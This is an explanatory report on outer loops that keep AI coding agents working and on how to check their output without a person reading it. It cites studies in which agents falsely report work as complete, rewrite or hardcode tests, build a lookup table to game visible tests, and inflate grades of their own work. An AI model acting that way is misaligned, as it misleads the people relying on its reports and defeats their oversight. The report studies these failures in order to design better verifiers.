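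AgentLoop also does little to help an agent that can't find what it is looking for. Its rules give missing evidence priority over stability, so the agent may repeat the same fruitless search until it reaches the limit on rounds. Zheng and colleagues saw a related pattern on GAIA, a set of questions that require research, where some requests still took very long because the evidence was hard to find. The rule that withdraws the search tool after several useless results handles this case better.

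### Stopping early and reporting success

The opposite error is to stop before the work is done and tell the user that it is finished. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check every part of a feature. The agent replied that all ten tasks were complete and the feature worked. The developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of the cases of misalignment that the study found.

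*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents have plenty of time. Its benchmark has 69 programming tasks, divided into 574 steps, and each step builds on the code the agent wrote in earlier ones. The agent has two to four hours per step. Tests, most of them hidden, then grade the result. Nine models attempted each task four times. Only 12 percent of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step left 77 to 93 minutes unused.

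Claude Opus 5.5 classified the agents' final messages in a sample of 2,157 steps without knowing which steps had passed. The messages from failed steps fell into the following categories.

| Final message | Share of failed steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Reports the step as complete and names no shortcoming | 52 |
| Names a failing check, missing feature or other problem | 26 |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3 |
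| No final report | 19 |

A report of success is weak evidence that a step has passed. Agents reported completion without naming a shortcoming in 73 percent of passed steps and 52 percent of failed ones, and 65 percent of all steps failed. The chance that a step failed despite such a report is therefore

0.65 × 0.52 / (0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.73) = 0.57.

An agent's report that it has completed a step lowers the estimated chance that the step failed only from 65 to 57 percent. Among steps reported complete, 26 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's had failed, compared with 82 percent of Grok 4.7's. Not all of these mistaken reports were careless or misleading. A single failed check fails a step, and some steps required the code to run faster than a reference solution, so correct code could still fail.

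More time might not have helped the agents. When the same model passed a step in some attempts and failed it in others, the passing and failing sessions lasted about equally long. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agents were limited by their own judgement of when the work was complete. They typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of two inputs to an email command, against the specification, to match a test it had written itself. A passing test is a better reason to stop than the model's claim that it has finished, but less so if the same model wrote the test.

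Even good tests may not cover the whole job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the false claims it examined, or 69.3 percent, overstated what the work had achieved, including 110 that overstated how complete it was. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". No test of the code could have caught its mistake, which was to create a new branch in the main repository when the pull request it was supposed to update used a branch in the contributor's own copy.

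Agents also stop early without hiding it. Sun and colleagues had language models classify the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and in 17 percent of them the agent gave up early or left out required files. Zeng and colleagues' agents named a specific problem in 26 percent of failed steps, and in those steps they stopped with a median of 66 minutes left. A program could have sent that problem back to the agent as its next instruction.

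## Loops that start the agent and prompt it again

An *outer loop* is a program that replaces the person who starts the agent, judges whether its work is finished and prompts it again. It takes over when the agent loop ends, which happens when the model stops calling tools. According to *The Coming Loop*, a 2026 essay by the software developer Armin Ronacher, if the work is unfinished, an outer loop can continue the same session, add another message, start a new session with a changed context, or send the task to another machine.

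### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The idea first became popular in spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) describes the two programs that started the trend. Toran Bruce Richards, who runs a small software company in Edinburgh, published Auto-GPT (now usually written AutoGPT) on 30 March. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for start-ups and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He built a prototype, which a friend jokingly named BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence.

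BabyAGI had only 105 lines of code, according to Nakajima's *babyagi* (2023), the program's README file. Simplified, it did the following:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat forever:
    task = first item in tasks
    result = model("do this task", objective, task, earlier results)
    save result in a database
    new = model("what else needs doing?", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks = model("put these in order", objective, tasks + new)
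```

The person supplied an objective and one task, and the model wrote all the later tasks. In Nakajima's original version, the first call to the model had no tools, so its "result" was only text about the task. The program then built the next tasks on that text.

Avram Piltch tried both programs for Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*. He asked BabyAGI for five how-to articles about Windows 11. It listed some topics and wrote the first article, but then kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. It kept going until Piltch stopped it.

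Auto-GPT spent about 45 minutes building a website for a company that Piltch had made up, without ever asking what the company did. Piltch had told it that the company collected no data about users, but the site's privacy policy listed data the company might collect. In another session, Auto-GPT wrote that it would test a tutorial on a group of users, and about ten seconds later it wrote that it had used their feedback. By default it requested approval before each step, though a user could approve the next hundred at once.

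Most people had given up on both programs by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). The article attributes this to compounding errors, which it illustrates with an experiment by the computer scientist Stephane Ross, who trained a neural network to imitate Ross's driving in a video game. Ross drove well, so the recordings rarely showed how to return to the middle of the road. When the network drifted slightly, it faced a situation it had hardly seen, made a worse mistake and eventually left the track. GPT-4 had learned mostly by imitating text, and it similarly failed to recover from small early mistakes.

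During 2024, laboratories expanded training by trial and error, which lets a model practise such recoveries. The company behind Bolt.new, a tool that builds apps from a prompt, tried to make a similar product in early 2024 but found the models too inaccurate. It succeeded with models released in the middle of that year.

BabyAGI's design also had gaps that better models could not have fixed. Nothing in its loop checked whether a task was done, the model could rewrite the whole task list after every step, and the program had no way to end. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that the most immediate risk was running up a large bill by accident.

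### The Ralph loop

Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, returned to the idea with a coding agent in place of a bare model. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, reduces the technique to one line of shell code, and names it after a dim but cheerful boy in *The Simpsons*:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The line sends the same file of instructions to the agent, waits for the agent to finish and sends the file again. Each pass starts with an empty context, so the agent knows only what the prompt and the project's files contain. In Huntley's main project, a new programming language called CURSED, the prompts had the agent do roughly this:

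1. Read the specifications and a to-do list, `fix_plan.md`.
2. Choose the most important item.
3. Search the existing code to make sure that nobody has already written it.
4. Write the code and run the tests for that part.
5. Update the to-do list, and add anything learned about building the project to another file, `AGENT.md`.
6. Save the changes to the project's version history.

As in BabyAGI, the model picks its next task and maintains the task list. But here it follows specifications that Huntley worked out with an agent beforehand, and the compiler and tests can reject its work. Huntley insists on one item per pass because results get worse as the context fills. When the list goes wrong, Huntley deletes it and runs the loop with a different prompt, which tells the model to compare the code with the specifications and write a new list.

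Huntley also tells the agent to record why each test exists, because on a later pass it will have the test but not the reasoning behind it. Without that note, the agent may not be able to tell whether a failing test indicates a fault in the code or is out of date.

The agent's text search sometimes missed existing code, so the agent wrote the same feature twice. It often wrote placeholders instead of full features. Huntley took a month to notice that the specification defined one keyword in two contradictory ways, which had wasted a lot of work. On some mornings the code no longer compiled, and Huntley had to choose between restoring an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix the current one.

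Huntley thinks the technique could replace most outsourced work on new software, but offers little evidence beyond CURSED, an unfinished language. CURSED was also partly supervised. Huntley watched the agent's output as it worked and adjusted the prompt after each bad habit, so the loop automated sending the next instruction but not deciding what it should be.

### Loop engineering

In June 2026, the practice got a name and a large audience. *Designing Loops*, a guide from the software company Software Mansion, dates the two best-known statements. On 2 June, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, described writing loops as the step after managing several agent sessions by hand. On 7 June, the developer Peter Steinberger wrote, "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents."

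*Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), published the same day, lists the parts a loop needs: scheduled automations, separate working copies, written project knowledge ("skills"), connections to other tools, helper agents, and memory stored outside the conversation. A year earlier, developers had to write and maintain many scripts to get all of this. By June, both Codex and Claude Code included every part.

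Macedo defines a *loop specification* as a reusable document that a person writes and gives to a harness. It sets out a trigger, a goal, the work to do, a check on the result and a rule for stopping, with a record of progress on disk. Macedo decides whether a task needs a loop by asking whether the result of one round changes what happens in the next. By this criterion, a program that emails a list of failed tests every night is only a scheduled job.

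The term "loop engineering" is used inconsistently. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the agent loop itself, the cycle of planning, acting and observing. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as agents that repeat cycles of work until a stop condition is met, which covers both the agent loop and the loops that start the agent and prompt it again.

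### A nightly loop for failed tests

Osmani describes a loop that runs every morning, reads the previous day's test failures and drafts repairs. The version below runs at night and handles only the failures. It keeps its notes in `triage.md` and submits each repair as a *draft pull request*, a proposed change that a person can review before merging it into the main code.

```
every night at 02:00:
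    failures = failed tests that triage.md does not list as blocked
    if there are no failures:
        write "nothing to do" in triage.md and end
    for each failure:
        write triage(failure) in triage.md

function triage(failure):
    copy = new working copy of the project
    repeat up to 3 times:
        run agent(prompt, project rules, triage.md, failure) in copy
        write what the agent tried in triage.md
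        if verify(copy) passes:
            open a draft pull request
            return "success"
        if the agent needs something only a person can supply:
            return "blocked"
        if the same check has failed twice for the same reason:
            return "stalled"
    return "exhausted"
```

The line that runs the agent starts a whole agent loop, which may make dozens of model calls. This program meets Macedo's test because a failed repair changes the next attempt, and the notes change which tests the program tries the next night.

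**Trigger.** A loop can start when a person runs it, at a set time, or after an event such as a new test failure. In Claude Code, a developer can save a prompt, a project and a set of connections as a task. The task runs on Anthropic's servers, so the developer can close the laptop, according to the company's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*. Anthropic now calls these "scheduled tasks", and one task can have several triggers. For instance, a review task could run every night, after each release and for every new pull request.

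Events are better triggers than schedules when work arrives irregularly. If one test fails per day and the loop checks every hour, at least 23 of its 24 daily runs find nothing. A nightly schedule wastes fewer runs, but a failure may go unaddressed for most of a day.

The Claude Code team sorts loops by what starts the next turn and what ends the work. The first three columns of this table follow Software Mansion's summary, and the last shows how each type could be applied to failed tests.

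| Type | What starts it | What ends it | Use with failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-based | A person's prompt | The agent thinks it is done or asks for input | A developer asks why one test fails |
| Goal-based | A person's prompt | A verifier confirms the goal, or the run reaches its turn limit | "Work until this test passes" |
| Time-based | An interval or schedule | A person cancels it, or the watched work is done | Check a slow build every ten minutes |
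| Proactive | An event or schedule | Each run meets its own goal | The nightly loop |

**Goal.** Macedo prefers goals that a program can check, such as "the failed test passes and no other test starts to fail", because they give the loop a clear point at which to stop, unlike "improve the tests". Macedo ranks verifiers from automatic assertions down to a person's approval. The goal should also forbid shortcuts such as deleting the failed test, which would remove the failure too.

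**Separate working copies.** Two agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's changes. A *git worktree* prevents this by giving each agent its own folder and branch, with a shared version history. In the nightly loop, a bad repair attempt affects only its own copy, so the other repairs can continue.

**Written project knowledge.** The agent starts every run without any information about the project's customs. A *skill* is a folder with an instruction file, and sometimes scripts, that the agent reads when a task calls for it. The skill for this loop might explain how to run the tests, which of them need a network connection, and why the team never lengthens a timeout to make a test pass. Software Mansion advises keeping the procedure in the skill and the timing in the loop, so that nobody has to maintain a huge prompt inside a schedule.

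Connectors link the agent to other tools, so it can read the test results, open the pull request and update the team's list of known problems. With access only to files, it could write a fix but not submit it.

**Helper agents.** One agent can write a repair and another can review it, using different instructions and perhaps a different model. Osmani considers this the most useful structural choice. In a pattern that Software Mansion calls "Chief of Staff", a further agent manages the others and writes no code. It checks the state of each repair at intervals and decides which worker should get the next instruction. For example, it can hold back a repair until the one it depends on is ready.

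Helpers use more tokens, and nested limits multiply. If eight tests fail and each gets three attempts of up to 40 turns, the loop can make up to 960 model calls in one night. A reviewing agent with 20 turns per attempt would raise that maximum to 1,440. The loop therefore needs a limit for the whole night as well as limits on each part.

**Named end states.** Macedo wants each loop to report one of five named end states, and never to count an error or running out of budget as success. If a run simply ends, the developer learns little from that the next morning.

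| End state | What happened | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The test passes and nothing else broke | Reviews the draft pull request |
| Nothing to do | No test failed | Nothing |
| Blocked | The test needs a password that has expired | Supplies a new one |
| Stalled | Two repairs led to the same error | Reads both attempts and looks for another cause |
| Exhausted | Three attempts failed in different ways | Decides whether to allow more attempts |

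The last two states call for different responses. A stalled agent has probably misunderstood the problem, so more attempts would waste money, while an exhausted one may have been getting closer. Software Mansion adds that a loop should alert a person immediately if something surprising happens, such as a repair changing unrelated files.

These states also make the cost of the loop easier to judge. Macedo suggests dividing the total cost by the number of changes that pass checking. If a night's run costs $40 and produces five acceptable repairs, each repair costs $8. If the loop runs every night for a week and produces none, it has wasted $280.

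### Why long runs need memory on disk

If the nightly loop kept all its work in one conversation, the context would fill up. Suppose each failed test adds 30,000 tokens of code, error messages and attempts. Five tests would nearly fill the 170,000 tokens that Huntley counts as usable. Quality may decline earlier. Huntley noticed worse output from Claude 3.7 starting at about 147,000 tokens, although its advertised window was 200,000. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, an interview with Huntley, calls this problem "context rot". Macedo cites research showing that models make the least use of material deep inside a long context.

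Compaction makes room but can lose early instructions, and the risk adds up over a long run because each new summary is based on the previous one. If a rule such as "never lengthen a timeout" had a 95 percent chance (an invented figure) of surviving each compaction, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of surviving ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). A good summary might keep important rules far more reliably. A rule in a file that the harness loads at the start of every run doesn't depend on the summary.

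Restarting with a fresh context can also save money, even though the agent has to reread its files. The earlier example had 100 turns, with a starting context of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per turn. The same work could be split into five runs of 20 turns, each starting with an extra 10,000 tokens of specifications and notes.

| | Tokens read | Equivalent at full price, with reuse |
|---|---|---|
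| One run of 100 turns | 5,450,000 | 638,600 |
| Five runs of 20 turns | 2,450,000 | 398,000 |

The five runs read 55 percent fewer tokens and cost 38 percent less after the discount for reused tokens. The saving would disappear if the agent spent many extra turns working out where the last run had stopped, so the notes have to make that clear.

Notes also have to be short and correct. Macedo cites research in which agents that accumulated experience without sorting it did worse than agents with no experience. If an agent records in `triage.md` that the network caused a failure when the real cause was a faulty clock, every later run starts from the wrong diagnosis. Huntley's habit of throwing away the to-do list is a crude remedy. A less drastic one is to record the evidence for each note and delete notes that later runs contradict.

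If the work fits in one context window, Macedo suggests Claude Code's `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until a fast model judges that the transcript meets the stated condition. For longer work, Macedo recommends a Ralph loop that rereads its files on each iteration.

### What fifty published loops contain

Macedo also read all fifty entries in the Loop Library, a public catalogue, and classified them by hand to study how people design loops in practice.

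| Feature | Share of the 50 loops (%) |
|---|---|
| A person starts the loop | 78 |
| A schedule starts it | 12 |
| An event starts it | 10 |
| One agent does everything | 78 |
| One agent works and another checks | 18 |
| A manager directs helpers | 4 |
| Names its end states | 74 |
| Sets a goal that a program can check | 66 |
| Requires a person's approval at some point | 36 |
| Develops lasting memory | 32 |
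| Uses named, reusable skills | 20 |

Macedo concludes that designers have made more progress on deciding when the work is done than on running it without a person. Only 11 of the 50 loops start by themselves, and only 16 develop the kind of memory that would let one night's run build on the last.

The figures come from one catalogue. Macedo alone chose the categories and classified every entry, inferring some answers from unclear text, so another reader might have classified some loops differently. The entries are also recipes for other people to copy. A recipe with the instruction "run this" counts as started by hand even if half its users schedule it, so the share of loops in actual use that start automatically could be much higher. The low figure for memory is harder to explain this way, because a loop can keep notes only if its recipe specifies where to store them.

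### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used an outer loop for a much larger job. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The agents worked for two weeks in early 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 with no internet access.

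| | |
|---|---|
| Agents working in parallel | 16 |
| Claude Code sessions | Nearly 2,000 |
| Tokens read | 2 billion |
| Tokens written | 140 million |
| Total cost of the model | Just under $20,000 |
| Length of the compiler | About 100,000 lines |

That comes to about $10 per session and 20 cents per line. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three processor families. It passes 99 percent of the tests in most standard test suites.

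Each agent ran in a Ralph-style loop inside its own container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the code. When a session ended, the loop started another with a fresh context that contained no information about the project, so Carlini told the agents to keep detailed README and progress files.

The agents chose their own tasks, with no manager assigning them. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another task. After finishing, the agent merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the text file. Some agents had standing roles, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation.

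This arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could work on a different one. It stopped working when the agents began compiling Linux, which was effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, to get the agents working in parallel again. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the system worked, the fault was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the program moved some of those files to GCC and tried again until it had narrowed down the fault's location. Different agents could then work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so Carlini had to add a search for such pairs.

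Feng and colleagues argue that large tasks become too big for a single agent because it must do all the work in one context, mostly one step at a time. The compiler project only partly supports this. Extra agents helped when the work came in separate pieces, but they didn't help with Linux until Carlini found a way to divide that work.

Left alone, the agents would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a 1 or 10 percent sample. Late in the project, new features frequently broke old ones, and Carlini made the automatic checks on each change stricter. One agent accidentally shut down every shell on its machine, including the one running its own loop.

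The finished compiler also had problems that neither Carlini nor the agents could fix. It relied on GCC for a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, still had faults, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produced slower code than GCC with none. However, Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

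The $20,000 does not include Carlini's own time, most of which went into the tests and the environment around the agents. Nobody told an agent what to do next, but Carlini watched for recurring mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. A compiler is also an unusually favourable project because it has large test collections and a trusted existing compiler to compare against. The result shows that an outer loop can keep agents working for two weeks when such checks exist, but it is much weaker evidence about projects where someone would first have to create them.

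### Agents that start tasks for consumers

Outer loops have since reached people who don't write software. OpenAI's Dots are personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts, without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's rival agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million users in the US and Canada in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

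An agent of this kind, like the nightly loop, needs a time to start, a goal and a test that ends the work. A developer chooses these for the nightly loop, but the user of this agent probably hasn't written any of them down. An office assistant that noticed a calendar clash and moved the design review by itself would have to infer that the user wanted it moved, and it would have no test suite to run before sending the nine notices.

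## Checking the work when nobody is reading it

An outer loop sends work back to the agent until a verifier accepts it, so when nobody reads the result, any mistake that the verifier misses stays in. More attempts don't make up for a poor verifier. Suppose each attempt is right with probability *q*, and the verifier accepts right work with probability *a* and wrong work with probability *f*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that an accepted result is right is

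*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*),

however many attempts the loop allows. With *q* at 0.3 and *a* at 1, an accepted result is right 81 percent of the time if the verifier lets through a tenth of the wrong work, and 46 percent if it lets through half. Extra attempts only make it likelier that the verifier will accept something. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the feedback and adjusts. It may then do better work, or it may find out what the verifier overlooks.

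### Five levels of verifier

Macedo ranks verifiers on five levels. The examples in this table come from the nightly loop that repairs failed tests, and the last column gives the share of the fifty published loops that rely mainly on each level.

| Level | What decides | Example | Share of loops (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An exact test | The failed test now passes | 50 |
| 2 | A written rule | A program rejects any repair that lengthens a timeout | 20 |
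| 3 | A delayed result from the field | The fault does not return in the week after release | 6 |
| 4 | A model as judge | A second model scores the repair against a list of criteria | 22 |
| 5 | A person | A developer reads the draft pull request and approves it | 2 |

Seventy percent of the loops rely on the first two levels, which give immediate results that don't depend on anyone's judgment. Most of the eleven loops that rely on a model judge add a separate checker or critic. Macedo warns mainly against treating a model's judgment as an exact test.

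The levels describe only how firm an answer is, so even the exact test at the top of the ladder can miss part of the job. It may pass when a repair has removed a feature, which a developer reading the pull request might notice. Macedo puts the person last because approval is supervision, which a loop cannot do by itself.

### When a model grades its own work

The easiest way to add a judge is to have the model that did the work also evaluate it. Macedo argues against this, relying largely on an experiment by Pan, He and colleagues (2024) in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. GPT-3.5 rewrote 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the model scored each version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Three people also graded each version by the same criteria.

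The model's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. A copy of the judge that saw one essay at a time scored much like the people did. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Both models are now old, but later experiments have found the same pattern under stronger pressure.

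Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and varied only the source of the reward. When the reward was a model's grade for its own summaries, it approached 0.95 out of 1, while the summaries scored about 0.05 for overlap with reference summaries. When the overlap score was the reward, it reached about 0.20. A third group graded their own work, but the grades did not affect their reward. Their grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

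In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to favour the answers it had accepted. The model's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. By Zhou's figures, roughly 28 percent of accepted answers were right before training and 21 percent afterwards, and the latter is barely better than accepting everything. In a control run that rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge did not become more lenient.

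The effect does not depend on training. Zhou also had a smaller Qwen model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and choose the one it judged best. The judge's approval rate exceeded the hidden-test pass rate by 20 percentage points when there was one program to choose from and by 59 points when there were 16. The pass rate itself barely changed, rising from 27 to 29 percent. An outer loop that retries until its own judge approves the result selects in a similar way.

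These were small models, and Zhou made the mathematics harder by having them answer without reasoning first. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so it must be small on easy work. When the models could reason, they got 76 to 88 percent right and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The gap could be larger on long programming jobs, since agents failed 65 percent of the steps in the Multi-step SWE experiments.

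Accuracy can also collapse with longer training, even as the reward keeps rising. This happened in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 study of rewards that come from a model's own judgements. Adding known answers to 1 percent of the prompts prevented the collapse.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write repairs for SWE-bench problems and rate them from 0 to 10. When models rated the repairs in a fresh conversation, they scored a working repair above a failing one in about 99 of 100 pairs. This fell to 92 when they rated a repair in the turn after writing it, and to 89 when they rated it in the same response. The inflated ratings went mainly to failing repairs. Telling a model that it had written the repair had little effect, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably help.

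Models do not always prefer their own work. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. According to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), the preference is clearest when models score free text. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents reviewed 117 AI-written papers, and the strictest and most lenient differed by 2.8 points on average, which was larger than any effect of favouritism. There is better evidence for the concerns that the judge shares a conversation with the writer and that it rewards answers for looking right.

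### Passing the tests without doing the job

Persuasive wording can't change the result of an exact test, but an agent can still pass the test without doing the work. In Macedo's examples, one agent edits the test instead of fixing the code, and another writes the expected output directly into the program.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of each feature. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination, such as a database query that joins two tables and groups the result. The specification required every combination, and a reference program passed both sets of tests.

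Nearly all the agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests under all three outer loops in the study: a Ralph loop, a loop that keeps the best version so far, and a search that branches out from promising versions. The gap was larger for larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

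The clearest case of gaming came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The outer loop discarded that compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

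Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. This is unfinished work rather than cheating, but the owner of an unattended loop would see the same passing test report in either case.

The tests can also leave out part of the job. Zhao and colleagues ran their tests on the compiler that Carlini's 16 agents wrote, and it passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Most of its failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three inputs to a function that takes two. The tests the agents had used during development contained only valid programs, so none of them required the compiler to detect errors.

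### A separate checker

The essay and code-repair experiments both support moving the review to a fresh session, which takes little effort. It is less clear whether the reviewer should also be a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then compared reviewers.

Claude scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original conversation on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 was not significantly better than Claude in a fresh session. One review from each model together found 56.7 percent of the errors, while two from Claude found 42.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than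 a different one. Song could not confirm that all the records of Claude's reviews were unedited.

Khullar and colleagues found a much larger benefit from a fresh conversation than Song did, perhaps because their models were judging their own mistakes. Song used planted errors, and the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured is smaller when someone else produced the work.

Even several independent judges can share a weakness. Zhou showed the mathematics answers to models from three families and accepted an answer only if all three approved. After training, this panel accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65 percent over three runs. The judges were checking whether answers looked right, and training had produced wrong answers that looked right to all of them.

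Making the judge solve the problem first was far more effective. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers when it had to write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was judging, and 71.9 percent when it was only told to recompute the result. However, the judge must be able to solve the problem. On the programming problems, answering first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge and slightly hurt one with 1.7 billion.

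For the nightly loop, the equivalent would be a checker that reads the specification and writes down the expected behaviour before it opens the repair. Zhou's method needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, and nobody has shown that it works as well on open-ended tasks.

### Hidden tests and tests that can fail

A hidden test set would have caught the lookup table, but it works only while it stays hidden. If the loop returns each hidden failure to the agent, or picks the version with the best hidden score, the hidden tests become another target to optimize for. A safer design runs them once, after the loop reports success, and sends any failure to a person.

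Showing the agent more tests is not a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. More tests seem to help an agent that could do the work but had no reason to, and they can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

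Hidden tests also miss some gaming. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a benchmark that lets agents tamper with tests, on which model judges detected gaming better than hidden tests did. A level-4 verifier can therefore be useful alongside a level-1 verifier if it checks for a different kind of fault.

A simpler precaution is to run each new test on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the repaired code, where it should pass. This catches a test that passes whatever the code does. It would not have caught the lookup table, which did turn failing tests into passing ones, and it would not catch a test that expects the wrong behaviour, like the one Qwen 3.8 Max wrote for its reversed email command. Macedo recommends the check but has no measurements of how many errors it prevents.

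The harness can make test files read-only so that an agent can't edit them. The grading standard needs the same protection. The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns that graders can become more permissive over time, which raises scores without improving the work.

### Autoresearch

Some loops pursue a number instead of a pass. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which an agent tries to improve the training script of a small language model:

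```
best = score of the original train.py
repeat:
    make one change to train.py
    train a model for five minutes
    new = score of that model
    if new is lower than best:
        keep the change
        best = new
    else:
        restore the previous train.py
```

The score, *validation bits per byte*, measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on, and lower is better. The agent may edit only `train.py`, not the file that prepares the data and calculates the score, and it cannot install new software. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. One session lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a drop of 2.8 percent.

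Software Mansion gives three conditions for this kind of loop: a measurable goal, a good test suite and isolated experiments. The tests matter because a program can become faster by doing less. In *Closing the Loop*, Lhotka (2026) counts a change as a failure if it makes the program slower or increases its memory use, even if every test passes.

Testing one change at a time shows which change made the difference. Suppose one edit improves the score by 0.003 and another worsens it by 0.001. If the loop tests them together, the score improves by 0.002 and the loop keeps both, whereas testing them separately would lead it to discard the bad one. But separate tests may also lead it to reject two edits that help only in combination, such as a larger batch of training data and the learning rate that suits it.

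Testing one change at a time does not protect against luck. Imagine that none of 100 changes has any effect and that the score merely varies from run to run. The *k*th score in a random series is the best so far with probability 1/*k*, so the loop would still keep about

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

changes. Repeating the training for each apparent winner, with different random starting values, would expose most of these.

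The number also has to track what people want. Autoresearch's number does this fairly well, since predicting unseen text is close to the purpose of a language model. Still, a change that helps in five minutes of training may not help in five days. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, included with *SpecBench*, used a weaker measure. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, and the researchers then measured whether training a whole model became faster. The gap between success on the first measure and on the second grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

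Asking the agents to review their own history for signs of gaming had inconsistent effects. With a review after every apparent improvement, the share of chip tasks with a gain only on the first measure fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent. On a set of scheduling and packing problems, the same procedure raised the share from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

### A product that passed its tests

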